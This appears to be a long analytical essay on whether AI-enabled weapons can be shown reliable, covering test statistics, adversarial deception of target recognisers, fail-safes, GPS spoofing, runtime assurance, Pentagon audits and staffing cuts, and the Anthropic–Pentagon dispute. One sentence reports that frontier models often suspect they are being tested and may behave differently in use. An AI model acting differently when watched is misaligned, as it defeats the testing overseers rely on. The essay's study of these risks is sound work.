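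A clean test record doesn't show that a system is reliable in conditions the test left out. Suppose a model gets one clear picture in 10,000 wrong and one snowy picture in 20. If all the test pictures are clear, it has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials without an error. If a tenth of the pictures in the war are snowy, it will be wrong about 0.5% of the time, five times the 0.1% limit that the test seemed to establish. Testers can include snow once they know it matters, but they may lack the pictures, because Chinese missile launchers are much harder to photograph in every kind of weather than pedestrians are.

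### An enemy, an update and a missing result

Unlike bad weather, an enemy will deliberately try to fool a model. Suppose a model mistakes any truck with a long pipe on its roof for a rocket launcher. If only one truck in 1,000 carries such a pipe, testers may never notice the mistake. An enemy who discovers it can put pipes on hundreds of civilian trucks to make the other side waste missiles. The rare error then becomes common, and people who drive those trucks die. Testers can hire a team to look for such tricks, but no number of trials without an error can show that the team has found them all.

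The model may also change after the test. Early in the war in Ukraine, American staff gathered new satellite pictures and had technology companies retrain Maven's algorithms overnight, Manson told Bateman. The old models couldn't cope with the snow, so retraining made sense. But if a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure and is then retrained, those trials are only indirect evidence about the new version. The army can run every new version through the same set of test pictures, which takes little time and will catch many cases where an update made the model worse. If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, though, they will gradually fit it to those pictures.

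Testing also requires someone to check the results, and many strikes are never reliably checked. If an air force learned of only one in 31 of its wrongful strikes, 3,000 strikes with no known error would show only that the true error rate was below about 3%, roughly thirty times the limit if every error were known. This is a realistic concern, because a count on the ground in Iraq found 31 times as many strikes that killed civilians as the coalition had counted. A combat record with no known errors is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless investigators look for victims.

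Plans are even harder to score than strikes. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, AI tools proposed courses of action faster than staff could, but some of the plans weren't viable. According to Breaking Defense (2025), an official called the errors subtle and said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The official's example, reported in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover. Someone who didn't know how the weapon worked would have marked that plan as correct. Scoring three thousand trials of such a system would take experts thousands of hours.

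Recent frontier models also often suspect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

### What self-driving cars achieved

Self-driving cars are the best evidence that a machine built around trained models can become safer than people at a dangerous task in public. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. The company analyzed those miles and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

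*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied the rule of three to road deaths. About 1.09 people then died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's record is about that long. That is ample for measuring injury crashes, which are much more common, but it could establish little about deaths even if there had been none.

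Waymo had advantages that armies lack. Its cars drove many of the same streets every day, and the company could start in one city and expand as results came in. American regulators require companies to report crashes, which can be compared with police and insurance records of crashes by human drivers. Other drivers make mistakes, but few of them look for ways to make the cars' software injure someone.

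Even so, the record didn't carry over to every kind of road. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. When a machine's reliability depends on the setting, it seems reasonable to restrict where it is used. A military could similarly withdraw a drone from towns after a few near misses and keep using it at sea.

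Mary Cummings draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same industry. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, sorts self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 by cause:

| Cause | Share of crashes | Did designers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for something that isn't there, and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% | No |
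| Unexpected actions by other people | 33% | No |
| Missed detection, such as a pole, gate or flooded road | 10% | Yes |
| Bad plan, such as an unsafe path around a cyclist | 7% | Yes |

Designers had anticipated the causes of only 17% of crashes. The other causes became apparent once the cars were on real roads, which is why Cummings argues that simulation alone can't prepare a weapon for combat. The argument is strong because engineers build a simulator from the problems they know about, so it is least likely to contain the ones that would surprise them.

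One crash shows how such a problem can go unnoticed. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, another company. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensor pointing. Its accelerometers had registered a collision, but it then pulled over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is usually safe, and nobody had prepared the car for a case in which it wasn't.

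The table is weaker evidence that the cars are dangerous, because it gives shares of crashes, not rates. A vehicle was struck from behind in 50% of the cars' crashes, but if the cars crashed rarely, that may be fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. About 30% of human drivers' crashes also involve a vehicle struck from behind, so false detections probably didn't cause all of these crashes among the cars.

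Cummings also argues that it is false to claim AI drives better than people, because every company uses remote operators to help cars that get stuck. Waymo's figure does describe the cars and their remote operators together, but that is the right thing to measure if passengers always have both. The comparison is therefore most relevant to weapons when people can still intervene, and less relevant to a drone that has lost its radio link and can't get help from a remote operator.

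### What military guidance requires

Armies usually test AI in stages. Developers first measure the model's performance by itself, then testers try the whole system with its sensors and operators. Monitoring is supposed to continue after the system enters service. American, British and NATO documents call for testing robustness, security, safety and teamwork with operators as well as accuracy. Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for American autonomous weapons, including new tests after software changes. Officials outside the test organisation approve the system and decide how much risk to accept.

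The US Army tested Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how soldiers began with simple simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. Such exercises are a good way to test whether the steps from detection to strike work together. They would show less about whether the software could tell a school from a barracks, unless the range included buildings resembling each.

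AI agents are harder to test. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that they can't support a broad claim that such a system is reliable. That conclusion rests mostly on reasoning about how agents work, because few results are available from agents in the field. Classified programmes may also have better methods.

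Reliability is hard to test partly because an agent takes many steps, and each depends on the ones before. If every step is right 999 times in 1,000 and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a task of 50 steps will go wrong about 5% of the time. Testers who check only the final answer may also miss a bad step that did no harm in the test, such as consulting the wrong database.

Ordinary testing saves effort by grouping similar cases and trying one from each group. This works poorly when small differences between cases matter. In the paper's example, an agent proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance team between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force attacks. A tester who grouped both as "unit transfers" might try only the harmless one.

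An agent can also change without anyone updating it. One that tracks ships for several weeks stores its own guesses in memory alongside sensor observations, and officers who take over later may be unable to tell them apart. The software still has the version number that testers approved, so nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the memory would restore the tested system but make it much less useful.

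Using several agents together adds another source of error. One might plan supplies, another strikes and a third surveillance. Each plan could be sound by itself, but different plans could assume that the same troops will be in different places. Testing the agents one at a time would never reveal the conflict. Testing them together is better but gives noisy results. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

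### What testing can still establish

Testers can support narrower claims. They might show that an agent reliably proposes reconnaissance routes in one region for 30 days, with a fixed set of data sources. They can grade each step it takes as well as its final answer, and repeat the same task many times to learn how much its answers vary. Engineers can add rules that block high-consequence actions and test those rules separately. The paper also recommends giving test evidence an expiry date, which would have been useful for the intelligence entry on the school in Minab too. It recommends making a named authority responsible for the uncertainty that remains.

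An army can also extend a weapon's use in stages, as Waymo did with its cars. It could begin with targets far from civilians, investigate every error and near miss, and move to harder settings only when the results justified it. This takes skilled testers, and Cummings warns that the US government has cut its AI testing workforce.

Testing is much better at showing that a system is bad than that it is good. A dozen pictures from the new angle would have been enough to reveal the problem with the Air Force model that was wrong three times in four. So even a small test in the place where an army plans to fight is worth doing before the first attack, because it will expose the worst mismatches. A failed test is also easier to interpret than a passed one, because if the weapon got half the trials wrong, it doesn't matter much whether they were perfectly representative.

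Safeguards can make reliability easier to show by testing. Suppose an army wants fewer than one in 1,000 civilian objects to be wrongly flagged by the model and then approved by the officer who reviews its flags. Testing the two together would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and most of them wouldn't test the officer because the model would have raised no flag. The army could instead test the model first, then test officers on false flags. If the model wrongly flags ten of 1,000 civilian objects, its error rate is below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. If officers then catch all of 60 false flags, they miss fewer than 5%, also with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives about 0.085%, which meets the target with at least 90% confidence.

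The 60 false flags have to be errors that model actually made, mixed with real targets so that the officers don't know which is which. At a 1% error rate, testers would need around 6,000 labelled pictures to collect 60. The model can process these in minutes, and the officers need to see only the ones it flagged. The officers should also work at the pace they would face in war, because someone who catches all 60 errors with an hour for each may catch far fewer with 20 seconds.

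## Whether a weapon has a safe state to fall back on

No test covers every situation a weapon will meet, so designers also build in fail-safes, which are mechanisms that put the weapon into a safe state when something goes wrong. A safe state is one in which the weapon can do no wrongful harm, such as being disarmed or back at base.

A fail-safe needs a way to detect a problem, a safe state, and the means to reach it in time. A gun bolted to a ship can have all three, because a sailor who sees it tracking an airliner can switch it off before it fires. A winged drone diving at a bus may have none of them. Its model has labelled the bus a troop carrier with high confidence, so nothing on board signals a problem. The drone can't stop in mid-air, and it will hit the bus in two seconds.

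According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the vast majority of older autonomous weapons stayed in one place, and operators supervised almost all of them in real time. Such weapons can be made safe by switching them off, but a weapon that flies around looking for targets needs a more complicated safe state.

| Mechanism | What sets it off | Intended result | What it depends on |
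|---|---|---|---|
| Abort command | An operator sees an error | The weapon breaks off its attack | A working link and enough time |
| Lost-link routine | The radio signal stops | The weapon turns back, circles or lands | Knowing its own position |
| Area limit | The weapon reaches a boundary | No attack beyond it | A true position |
| Time limit | A clock runs out | No attack afterwards | A working clock |
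| Disarming | Any of the above | The warhead can't go off | An arming device that still responds |
| Self-destruction | A timer or a command | The weapon blows itself up | A working charge and nobody nearby |
| Self-deactivation | A battery runs down | The weapon can no longer fire | Nothing except time |

When a trained model picks the targets, the hardest part of falling back to a safe state is often detecting that something is wrong. The ICRC suggests that a fail-safe could deactivate a system when it malfunctions or meets an unknown environment. A dead camera or a failing battery is easy to detect. A misidentification is not a malfunction in this sense, because every component is working. An unknown environment is also hard to detect, since the software has to detect that its surroundings are unfamiliar. An alarm triggered by low confidence wouldn't have caught the errors of the Air Force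 model, which was 90% confident but right only 25% of the time.

People can miss the signs too. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant disbelieved some of their instruments during the 1979 accident because the readings didn't fit their idea of how the plant could behave. UNIDIR warns that "no technology is fail-safe", which is a good reason to ask how often each mechanism works but doesn't justify leaving it out.

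### Abort commands

To stop a weapon that is already attacking, an operator has to know what is happening and have both enough time and a working switch or radio link. Suppose a drone starts its dive 400 metres from a truck and flies at 40 metres per second, so it hits in ten seconds. If the operator needs four seconds to notice children beside the truck and two to decide, and the drone needs three to receive the command and pull out, the children survive by one second. If the dive started 300 metres away, the drone would hit in 7.5 seconds, before the operator could stop it.

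Jamming can stop an operator from both seeing through a drone's camera and controlling the drone. If the same radio link carries the video and the commands, jamming it prevents the operator from seeing the children and from sending the abort command.

Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt from senior review only if it protected a crewed base or vehicle and had people with it. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted that directive, explains in *Noteworthy* that those people could physically shut the weapon down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped the requirement for people to be with the weapon, so a weapon can now be exempt even if its operators are elsewhere on a network. They must still be able to stop it, but they may have only a radio or data link, which an enemy could jam, unlike a switch they can reach by hand.

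A designer can also decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. If the weapon attacks unless it receives an abort command, jamming removes the safeguard. It is much better for bystanders if the weapon attacks only while it keeps receiving permission, because jamming then stops the attack, but this also gives the enemy a way to disable the weapon.

### When the radio link is lost

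The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that a weapon that lost its communications link would not select and attack new targets by itself. It could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had already chosen.

The 2023 directive doesn't contain this rule. Its absence may matter little in practice, because a drone that is meant to choose new targets without a link is an autonomous weapon, and most weapons with such a mode need senior approval. But the old rule also covered accidents. Suppose a drone loses its link and its tracker slips from the truck the pilot chose to the one behind it. The drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to choose a target. Only the new directive's general duty to minimise failures now applies to such an accident, although the Department of Defense lists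 jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

Jamming gives designers a strong reason to let drones continue an attack after losing the link to their operator. If jamming cuts the link in 60% of dives, an army whose drones then break off needs 250 of them to complete as many attacks as 100 drones that continue. Ukrainian firms developed last-mile homing for this reason. Commanders may also give up the link voluntarily. UNIDIR points out that a commander who wants surprise may value radio silence more than the ability to shut a weapon down.

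A drone that continues its attack after losing its link can still be limited in where it strikes. If the link drops 500 metres from a parked truck and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, it will reach the truck in 25 seconds. Its software could forbid it to strike more than 30 metres from where the pilot last confirmed the truck, even if the tracker is following something farther away. Onboard motion sensors can estimate the drone's position fairly well over such a short flight without satellites.

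The same rule is much weaker for a moving truck. At 15 metres per second, the truck could travel 375 metres in any direction before the drone arrived, so the area in which the drone could strike would have to be about 156 times as large and could contain many other trucks. The army could reasonably let drones finish attacks on parked vehicles but make them abandon attacks on moving ones in towns.

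### Limits on time, area and number of shots

A rule against attacking buses fails if the model doesn't recognise a bus. A time limit doesn't depend on recognition, so a weapon with a 30-minute limit has to stop when the time is up, however its model has classified the images.

The benefit is easy to estimate. The number of civilian objects that a searching drone wrongly flags is roughly

speed × width of view × time × civilian objects per square kilometre × false alarm rate.

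A drone that flies at 100 kilometres per hour and sees a strip half a kilometre wide covers 25 square kilometres in half an hour. If each square kilometre held 40 civilian objects and the drone wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would raise about 20 false alarms. If its commander cut the search to three minutes, it would raise about two. To get the same reduction by improving the model, engineers would have to cut its false alarm rate to 0.2%.

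The number of shots a weapon carries is the hardest limit to defeat. A drone with one warhead can't attack twice, whatever an enemy broadcasts or its model outputs. This protection weakens if an army launches 500 such drones, because a fault they share could still cause hundreds of wrongful attacks.

Missile crews already use a limit based on position and timing. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when their sensor switches on. Under the 2023 directive, these count as semi-autonomous if crews use them so that the sensor will probably see only the targets they chose. One way to do this is to switch the sensor on late. A sensor switched on 500 metres from the target covers about a sixteenth of the area it would cover from two kilometres. This puts fewer wrong objects in view, but the missile is more likely to miss a target that has moved.

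Scharre concludes that the 2023 directive prevents the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The 2023 version added the limit on area, since the 2012 version mentioned only time. But the directive doesn't set a maximum for either, so a commander could presumably set limits wide enough for a weapon to search a whole province for a day.

### False satellite signals

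An area limit depends on the weapon locating itself accurately. Many weapons work out their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or imitate. Jamming is less dangerous for bystanders than imitation because the weapon can detect that it has lost its position, and engineers can program it to treat an unknown position as outside the permitted area. When the signals are imitated, the weapon receives a believable but wrong position, and its software may calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it is far outside.

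On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones on their way to targets in Russia hit a fuel depot in Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had deliberately diverted them with electronic warfare. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls this the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses the tactic. Ukraine had an interest in blaming Russia, but Latvia gave the same explanation for a drone shot down there in June, according to CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot*.

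Ukrainian drones had also strayed into all three Baltic states in March, and one hit the chimney of a power plant. Such incidents have raised fears that the war could spread to NATO countries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NATO jets activated following airspace threat over Latvia*. The drones' navigation failed, which can happen with or without a trained model. An area limit that used the same satellite signals would have failed too.

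A timer can help because a false position doesn't affect it, as long as the drone doesn't also get the time from satellites. But a timer is imprecise on a long flight. A drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour would cover the 40 kilometres from the border to the depot in 16 minutes. If wind can change its arrival time by half an hour, a timer strict enough to stop it before the depot would also end many flights that were going well.

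Engineers could instead keep the warhead disarmed until two estimates of its position agree, for example one from satellites and one from a camera that compares the ground with a map. The estimates must be independent, because if the software regularly used the satellite position to correct the camera's estimate, a false satellite signal could gradually make both wrong.

A drone carrying explosives over a populated area may have no completely safe state, because it has to come down somewhere even if it detects the problem. Latvian officials at first said they hadn't shot down the drones in May because they couldn't guarantee the safety of people and buildings below, but the defence minister later said that such drones must be shot down. The drone's best option could be to disarm its warhead and steer for open ground, which still requires accurate position data.

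### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can make a machine safer by pairing its complicated controller with a simple one, a method called runtime assurance. The complicated controller normally runs the machine. When a monitor detects that the machine is too close to danger, the simple controller takes over and carries out a manoeuvre that engineers trust. The advantage is that engineers have to trust only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, so they don't have to prove anything about the complicated one.

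The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works this way, except that the complicated controller is the pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. The system compares the plane's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the plane upright and pulls up.

The calculation is basic physics. A plane that dives at angle γ and speed *v*, and then curves upward with acceleration *a*, loses a height of roughly

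(*v*² ÷ *a*) × (1 − cos γ).

A plane in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres while pulling up with an acceleration of about four times gravity. If the system takes a second to respond, the plane loses another 125 metres, so the system has to act by the time the plane is about 335 metres above the ground, plus a margin for error. It acts at the last instant, which presumably helps pilots accept it, because an earlier pull-up would interrupt pilots flying low on purpose.

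The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Some of those pilots might have recovered by themselves, but the system almost certainly saved one from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre in May 2016. It rolled his F-16 upright and pulled it out of the dive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how he later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system.

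Air Combat Command says the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure in testing that ended in 2010. The rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in 560, though pull-ups on the same flight may not be fully independent. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into the ground and says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

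This works because both the danger and the safe response are physical. The monitor needs only the plane's position, speed and direction and the height of the ground, not the reason for the dive. A steep climb is almost always safer than a crash, and an enemy can't change the terrain. AFRL says that the system relies on GPS and a terrain database, so a false satellite signal could make it check the plane's path against the wrong terrain. An old terrain map is less dangerous than an old target list, because mountains change much more slowly than the use of a building.

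A strike drone could have a similar controller for the physical part of its task. It could keep the warhead disarmed outside a set area, turn the drone back after 30 minutes and prevent a second attack. These limits would hold however complicated or unreliable the targeting model was, as long as the model couldn't change them. Keeping the controller separate from the model would also make updates easier to check. The 2023 directive requires testers to confirm after each software change that critical safety features still work, which is simpler if the change doesn't touch the code for those features.

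But no equation describes the danger that a truck is carrying a family. A monitor would need to identify the people inside, which is the same task the model does unreliably. Runtime assurance can therefore limit where, when and how often a weapon attacks, but it can't ensure that the weapon attacks the right object. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine what adequate fail-safes would look like for weapons that choose targets by machine learning. That doubt seems justified for identifying targets, but too pessimistic about enforcing physical limits.

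### When holding fire is dangerous

A drone attacking a truck can usually hold fire safely. If the truck turns out to be military, the army can look for it again. An exception is a rocket launcher about to fire at a town.

Missile defence is different because the people it protects are exposed when it stops. Suppose a battery's radar shows an object that is either a missile that will kill 20 people or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. Let *q* be the chance that it is a missile, and assume that the battery always hits what it shoots at. On average, 20*q* people die if the battery holds fire, and 2(1 − *q*) die if it fires. Firing leads to fewer deaths whenever *q* is above about 9%. A fail-safe that stopped the battery whenever *q* was below 90% would cause many more deaths than it prevented.

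The answer changes if the object could be an airliner like the one the USS Vincennes shot down, with 290 people on board. Firing would then lead to fewer deaths than holding fire only if *q* were above about 94%. So the level of confidence below which an air-defence weapon should hold fire depends on what else is flying. During the invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, allied planes vastly outnumbered incoming missiles.

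The 2023 directive reflects the danger of holding fire. Its definition of minimising failures doesn't require armed forces to remove all risk by never firing. This is sensible for a ship under attack, but the definition also applies to weapons that search for targets on land, where never engaging a doubtful target would often be a good policy.

A defensive weapon can have a fallback short of shutting down. It could hold fire on one doubtful object and keep shooting at the others, or ask the crew to decide about slow objects and fire automatically only at fast ones. Handing control to people has its own risks. The ICRC gives the example of an autopilot that suddenly returns control to a pilot who doesn't know what the plane is doing. A crew that has watched a screen for hours might be no better prepared to classify an aircraft in ten seconds.

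Sudden stops can also be dangerous outside war. A self-driving car whose fail-safe is to brake may cause a crash on a busy motorway. Its engineers have to find a better safe state, such as stopping at the side of the road. Even this can go wrong, as it did when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

### Devices that destroy or deactivate a weapon

Mines and cluster munitions are useful comparisons because they can remain dangerous long after a battle. A cluster munition scatters many small bombs, called submunitions, and some may fail to explode on landing. Designers can add a device that destroys a submunition if its main fuse fails, or a battery that runs down and leaves the submunition unable to fire.

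Even a small failure rate can leave many live submunitions when large numbers are used, and a backup device helps less if it fails for the same reason as the main fuse. Suppose the main fuse fails in 10% of 100,000 submunitions. Half of those failures happen because the submunition lands softly in mud or branches, which also keeps the self-destruct device from starting. In the other half, the self-destruct device fails 10% of the time. Then 5,500 submunitions, or 5.5%, remain live. A maker might instead multiply the two 10% failure rates and claim that only 1,000, or 1%, remain live.

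A test on hard, level ground could miss this entirely, so a maker could honestly report a failure rate that is far too low for a muddy field. Old stock, rough handling and drops from an unusual height could widen the gap further. The rate measured after a war is also uncertain, because people who clear the area can count the unexploded submunitions they find but may not know how many an army dropped. An army should therefore ask where a claimed rate comes from, and test on the kind of ground where it expects to fight.

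Self-deactivation is simpler than self-destruction because a battery runs down without any mechanism having to work. But it leaves the explosive in place, and someone who finds the weapon can't tell by looking whether it's still live. Farmers may have to stay out of a field of deactivated mines until a clearance team has checked it.

Among AI-enabled weapons, armed drones that crash or get lost are the most like unexploded submunitions. When a drone loses its link and comes down in a field, the crash may break the device meant to disarm it. Engineers could test for this by crashing drones into mud, trees and water and counting how many warheads stay live. The results should remain useful when the targeting model changes, as long as the disarming device stays the same.

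Self-destruct devices offer much less protection against misidentification. The ICRC notes that a mine can be highly reliable, because it goes off every time something heavy enough presses on it, and still be unpredictable, because nobody knows who will step on it. A device that destroys the mine after 30 days does not protect a child who steps on it on day three. An AI-enabled drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will likewise hit the bus long before its self-destruct timer runs out.

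## Whether safeguards stay in place under the pressure of war

A safeguard that passes every test can still protect nobody if an army leaves it without staff or bypasses it when it slows an attack. Suppose a program catches 90% of the 198 false flags in the drone survey. If it checks every flag, about 20 false ones get through. If commanders bypass it for 40% of the flags, about 91 get through. A program that caught only 60% but couldn't be bypassed would let through about 79.

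Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that commanders bypass the program at random. They are more likely to bypass it when rushed, which is also when analysts make more mistakes. If three-quarters of the false flags came in rushed periods when the program was switched off, it would stop only about 45 of the 198. Urgency would then contribute to both the errors and the missing check, as it may have at Minab, where commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data.

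Commanders also see the drawbacks of a safeguard much more clearly than its benefits. They know when a rocket launcher escapes while somebody waits for a new photograph, but they seldom hear when the photograph saves a family.

### What the auditors found

In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six tenets for "Responsible AI", its name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. They cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring, but they aren't binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office review of them, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction.

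GAO published its review, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. Ten parts of the department, including the Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency, each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| What GAO asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Had the team identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Were the project's requirements aligned with the tenets? | 4 said no |
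| Would anyone continuously monitor the system after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Posts filled in the office that promotes the tenets | 3 of 10 |
| Tasks unfinished in the department's plan to apply them | 29 of 64 |

The six teams that identified risks may have been the more careful ones. The other four may have had harmless projects, or may not have looked for risks. It is more clearly a problem that the three officials didn't know about monitoring, because distribution shift often shows up only once a model is in use. A team that doesn't monitor its model may not learn that its accuracy has fallen.

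The survey is too small to show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The auditors didn't pick their ten projects at random, and they warned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have decided who would do the monitoring.

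Officials answered the survey between June and August 2025, before the war with Iran, so it provides little evidence of how safeguards held up in wartime. But it suggests that some were incomplete before the fighting began.

The staffing figures cover the whole office, so they don't have the same sampling problem. If three people divided at least 378 projects among them, each project would get less than two working days a year. The office mainly writes guidance and tools and leaves the services to apply them, so it doesn't have to inspect each project. But officials told the auditors they wanted more access to people who understood the guidance. NPR reports that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the empty posts.

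The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The Marine Corps also reported that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, which is a serious gap because most targeting is classified.

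The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, and it did not answer NPR's question about when it would.

### Cuts to testing and civilian protection

The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that much of the office's work was redundant and not required by law.

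Testing continued after the cut because the Army, Navy and Air Force carry out most tests themselves. The cut affected the people outside those services who decide whether a test was hard enough. They matter most when a service wants a weapon quickly and has a reason to choose easy test conditions, such as clear weather for an image recogniser.

Liang reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would also make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts, while the Pentagon is seeking to cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

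The department also reduced the staff who help commanders avoid killing civilians. A 2022 plan had placed these staff in military headquarters and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them. Former staff told ProPublica in 2026 that about 200 people had worked on the programme, that the department had cut it by around 90%, and that the team at Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, had gone from ten people to one.

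Congress had written the centre into law, so the Pentagon couldn't simply abolish it, but the law didn't keep it staffed. A legal requirement for a minimum number of trained people at each headquarters would have made staff cuts harder.

The team's job is to work out where civilians live, study and get medical treatment, and one person can't do much of that for a list of 1,000 targets. Even a larger team might not have saved the school in Minab, since the military also needed someone with the authority to correct the target database.

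### The strategy of January 2026

In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and put the department on a wartime footing. He told officials to aim to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and he set up a board that can waive requirements that aren't in statute. Much of what protects people from a model's errors, including Directive 3000.09 and the Responsible AI tenets, is department policy, not statute.

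Approving updates quickly can improve safety. If a vision model fails in snow and its developers have a better version, approving it in two weeks instead of a year makes both soldiers and civilians safer, because the faulty model spends less time in use.

But the argument works only if the new version is better at the task, and OpenAI's latest flagship model guesses more often than the one before it. The Pentagon could use quick, automatic tests to catch many such changes within 30 days. It would have less time to see how officers work with the new model, such as whether they check its output less because it makes fewer obvious mistakes.

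According to GAO's summary, the strategy tells the department to measure how new AI affects the mission. Those measures could include wrongful attacks, but investigators may need months to learn who was in a building, while the number of targets struck is available the same evening. Officers will tend to improve whichever figure their superiors see first, which would be the number of targets struck.

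The strategy also redefined Responsible AI. Under the new definition, models should be free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This change led to the dispute with Anthropic.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In January, Hegseth instructed that AI contracts must permit "any lawful use", which was incompatible with both limits.

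Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th, partly because it thought its models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The war with Iran began on the 28th, when Claude was already in use inside Maven. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

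Two courts then reached different results because the government had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one of them, finding it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government may reject a supplier's terms as a customer, but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for them.

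On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that a person might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but held that the definition depended on what the company did, regardless of motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product.

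On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force for now.

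### Who should control a safeguard

The dispute was about use restrictions, but safeguards against error raise the same question of control. Someone has to decide what the filter blocks, when to change it and whether an officer may override it.

The government argues first that a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work the next morning. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's main memorandum on the risk, pointed out that Anthropic can change Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

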